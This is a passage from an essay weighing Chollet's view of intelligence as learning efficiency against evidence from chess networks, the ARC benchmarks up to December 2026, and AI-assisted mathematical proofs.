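The comparison probably makes the network look like a worse learner than it is. It became stronger at blitz than most masters, and a smaller network did fairly well with a tenth of the games. Many of the 10 million games also repeat each other, and Chollet's formula doesn't count repeated information as experience once the system has absorbed it. Even so, the difference is large enough that people very likely learn chess from fewer examples.

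Patel argued that people had a head start because their ancestors spent billions of years evolving to understand space and patterns. Chollet's paper treats some of this inheritance as knowledge that a fair test must take into account. Following a theory from developmental psychology, it lists basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. But it counts inherited ways of learning as part of intelligence itself, so a test need not correct for them.

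Evolution can't have supplied much knowledge of chess, because the modern rules are only about five centuries old. The human genome also has little room for detailed knowledge of any kind. It has about three billion letters, each holding at most two bits, so its capacity is at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and that has to describe the whole body.

Culture is harder to account for, because a master learns openings that other people took centuries to work out. The formula suggests a reasonable rule of counting the information that reaches the learner but not the effort that went into producing it. This means counting the information a reader gets from a chess book, what a baby is born with as a result of evolution, and the scores Stockfish gives the network, but not the decades of programming behind those scores.

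The same rule judges language models more favourably than Chollet did in the interview. A model's training text counts against it on tasks that the text helps to solve. Most of that text is irrelevant to a game invented after training, so it shouldn't lower the model's score there. If training has also made the model better at learning, this should count in its favour, just as an inherited ability to learn does for people.

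### How the ARC puzzles fell

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is the first with some rule applied, such as filling in every enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a stored answer should be useless.

In the 2024 interview, Chollet said that average people had scored about 85% on the test, and that a five-year-old could get more than half. The best language-model approach, by Jack Cole, had reached 35%. Cole's model had been trained on millions of generated puzzles, and its training continued during the test on each new puzzle's examples. Without that extra training it would have scored only 1% or 2%. Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but said that if one did, language models would "quite possibly" be on the way to general intelligence.

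Six months later, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored above 80%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize organisation then released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex grids, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
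|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | First ARC | Cole's model | 35% |
| December 2024 | First ARC | o3 preview | 87.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best language models | under 1% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (99.9% with reasoning kept) |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
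| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (100% with reasoning kept) |

The 2025 contest score comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the spring 2026 score from *ARC Prize benchmark reveals AI systems score under 1%* (Son), and the December scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Some of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were due to poor memory. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the official set-up. The organisers later found a similar gap when they tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, is better for comparing models, though the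 other gives a better idea of what a model can do.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as it discovered them and invented its own shorthand to track the board. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that worked in a similar way. The system tried a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable bits of code in files. Nobody trained its parameters on the test games, so it could learn about a particular game only by playing it. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

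This looks much more like composing a method than retrieving one. The pieces came from training, but composing, as Chollet describes it, also starts from stored pieces.

He could still object that the developers had prepared their systems for this kind of test. In 2024 he warned that someone could beat ARC by brute force if they generated enough similar puzzles, and said he wanted to see a model succeed without training that anticipated the test. Frieder's final entries did use parameters trained in advance by trial and error, and outsiders can't check how much GPT-6 Astra had practised on similar games.

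This objection also weakens ARC as a test of intelligence. Once developers know what the test looks like, they can train a system specifically to do well on it, as with chess. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the benchmark may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives this some support. Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1. The network learned impressively efficiently, but it can't do anything except ARC puzzles.

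Measuring the learning itself would be closer to Chollet's definition. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) did this with AI agents learning chess, Go and Hex, by comparing their results in new situations with the cost of their learning so far. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but its comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that higher final skill does not always mean higher efficiency. The efficiency figures depend on what companies charge for their models, so they don't purely measure how much a model learns from each example.

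### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics provide a different kind of evidence, because they have no known proof to recall. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their proof, which was checked by computer, shows that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

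The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies having seen this work. OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that the agents can think of such a method themselves. They would still have had to work out the rest of the proof after hearing about the method. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a result that Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

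On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about what a mathematician and a model can do together, though the late suggestion is hard to explain as recall of a known solution.

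With less famous problems, it is easier to mistake recall for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. In the Google project that produced five apparently new solutions to Erdős problems, another eight problems listed as open had already been solved in the literature. Such oversights are likely when few people have worked on a problem. It is very unlikely that everyone missed a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years.

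These proofs show that AI systems can do more than repeat complete answers. They are also strong evidence against Chollet's claim that language models are limited to fetching methods, at least for the models of 2026. A model could fetch many of the individual steps, but somebody or something had to combine them in a way that no one had before, which Chollet himself describes as composing.

The proofs are weaker evidence about efficiency. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a hundred years of continuous work. But mathematicians had spent many careers on the problem, so it isn't clear that the agents were less efficient than people. The agents also had help from Lean, which checks immediately whether a step is valid. Few other activities provide such quick and reliable feedback.

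Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one still holds. A proof shows that a system, perhaps with human help, could solve one problem, but it doesn't show how quickly the system would learn an unfamiliar task. But the 2026 results make it harder to argue that training on more data adds only skills, because models trained on vast amounts of text can now learn the rules of a new game in fewer moves than most people need.

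It is also still unclear where new ideas come from. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers think AI can now work exhaustively through a problem once someone has stated it formally. Their next test, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones. The test will be difficult to design, since mathematicians also build new ideas largely out of old ones.
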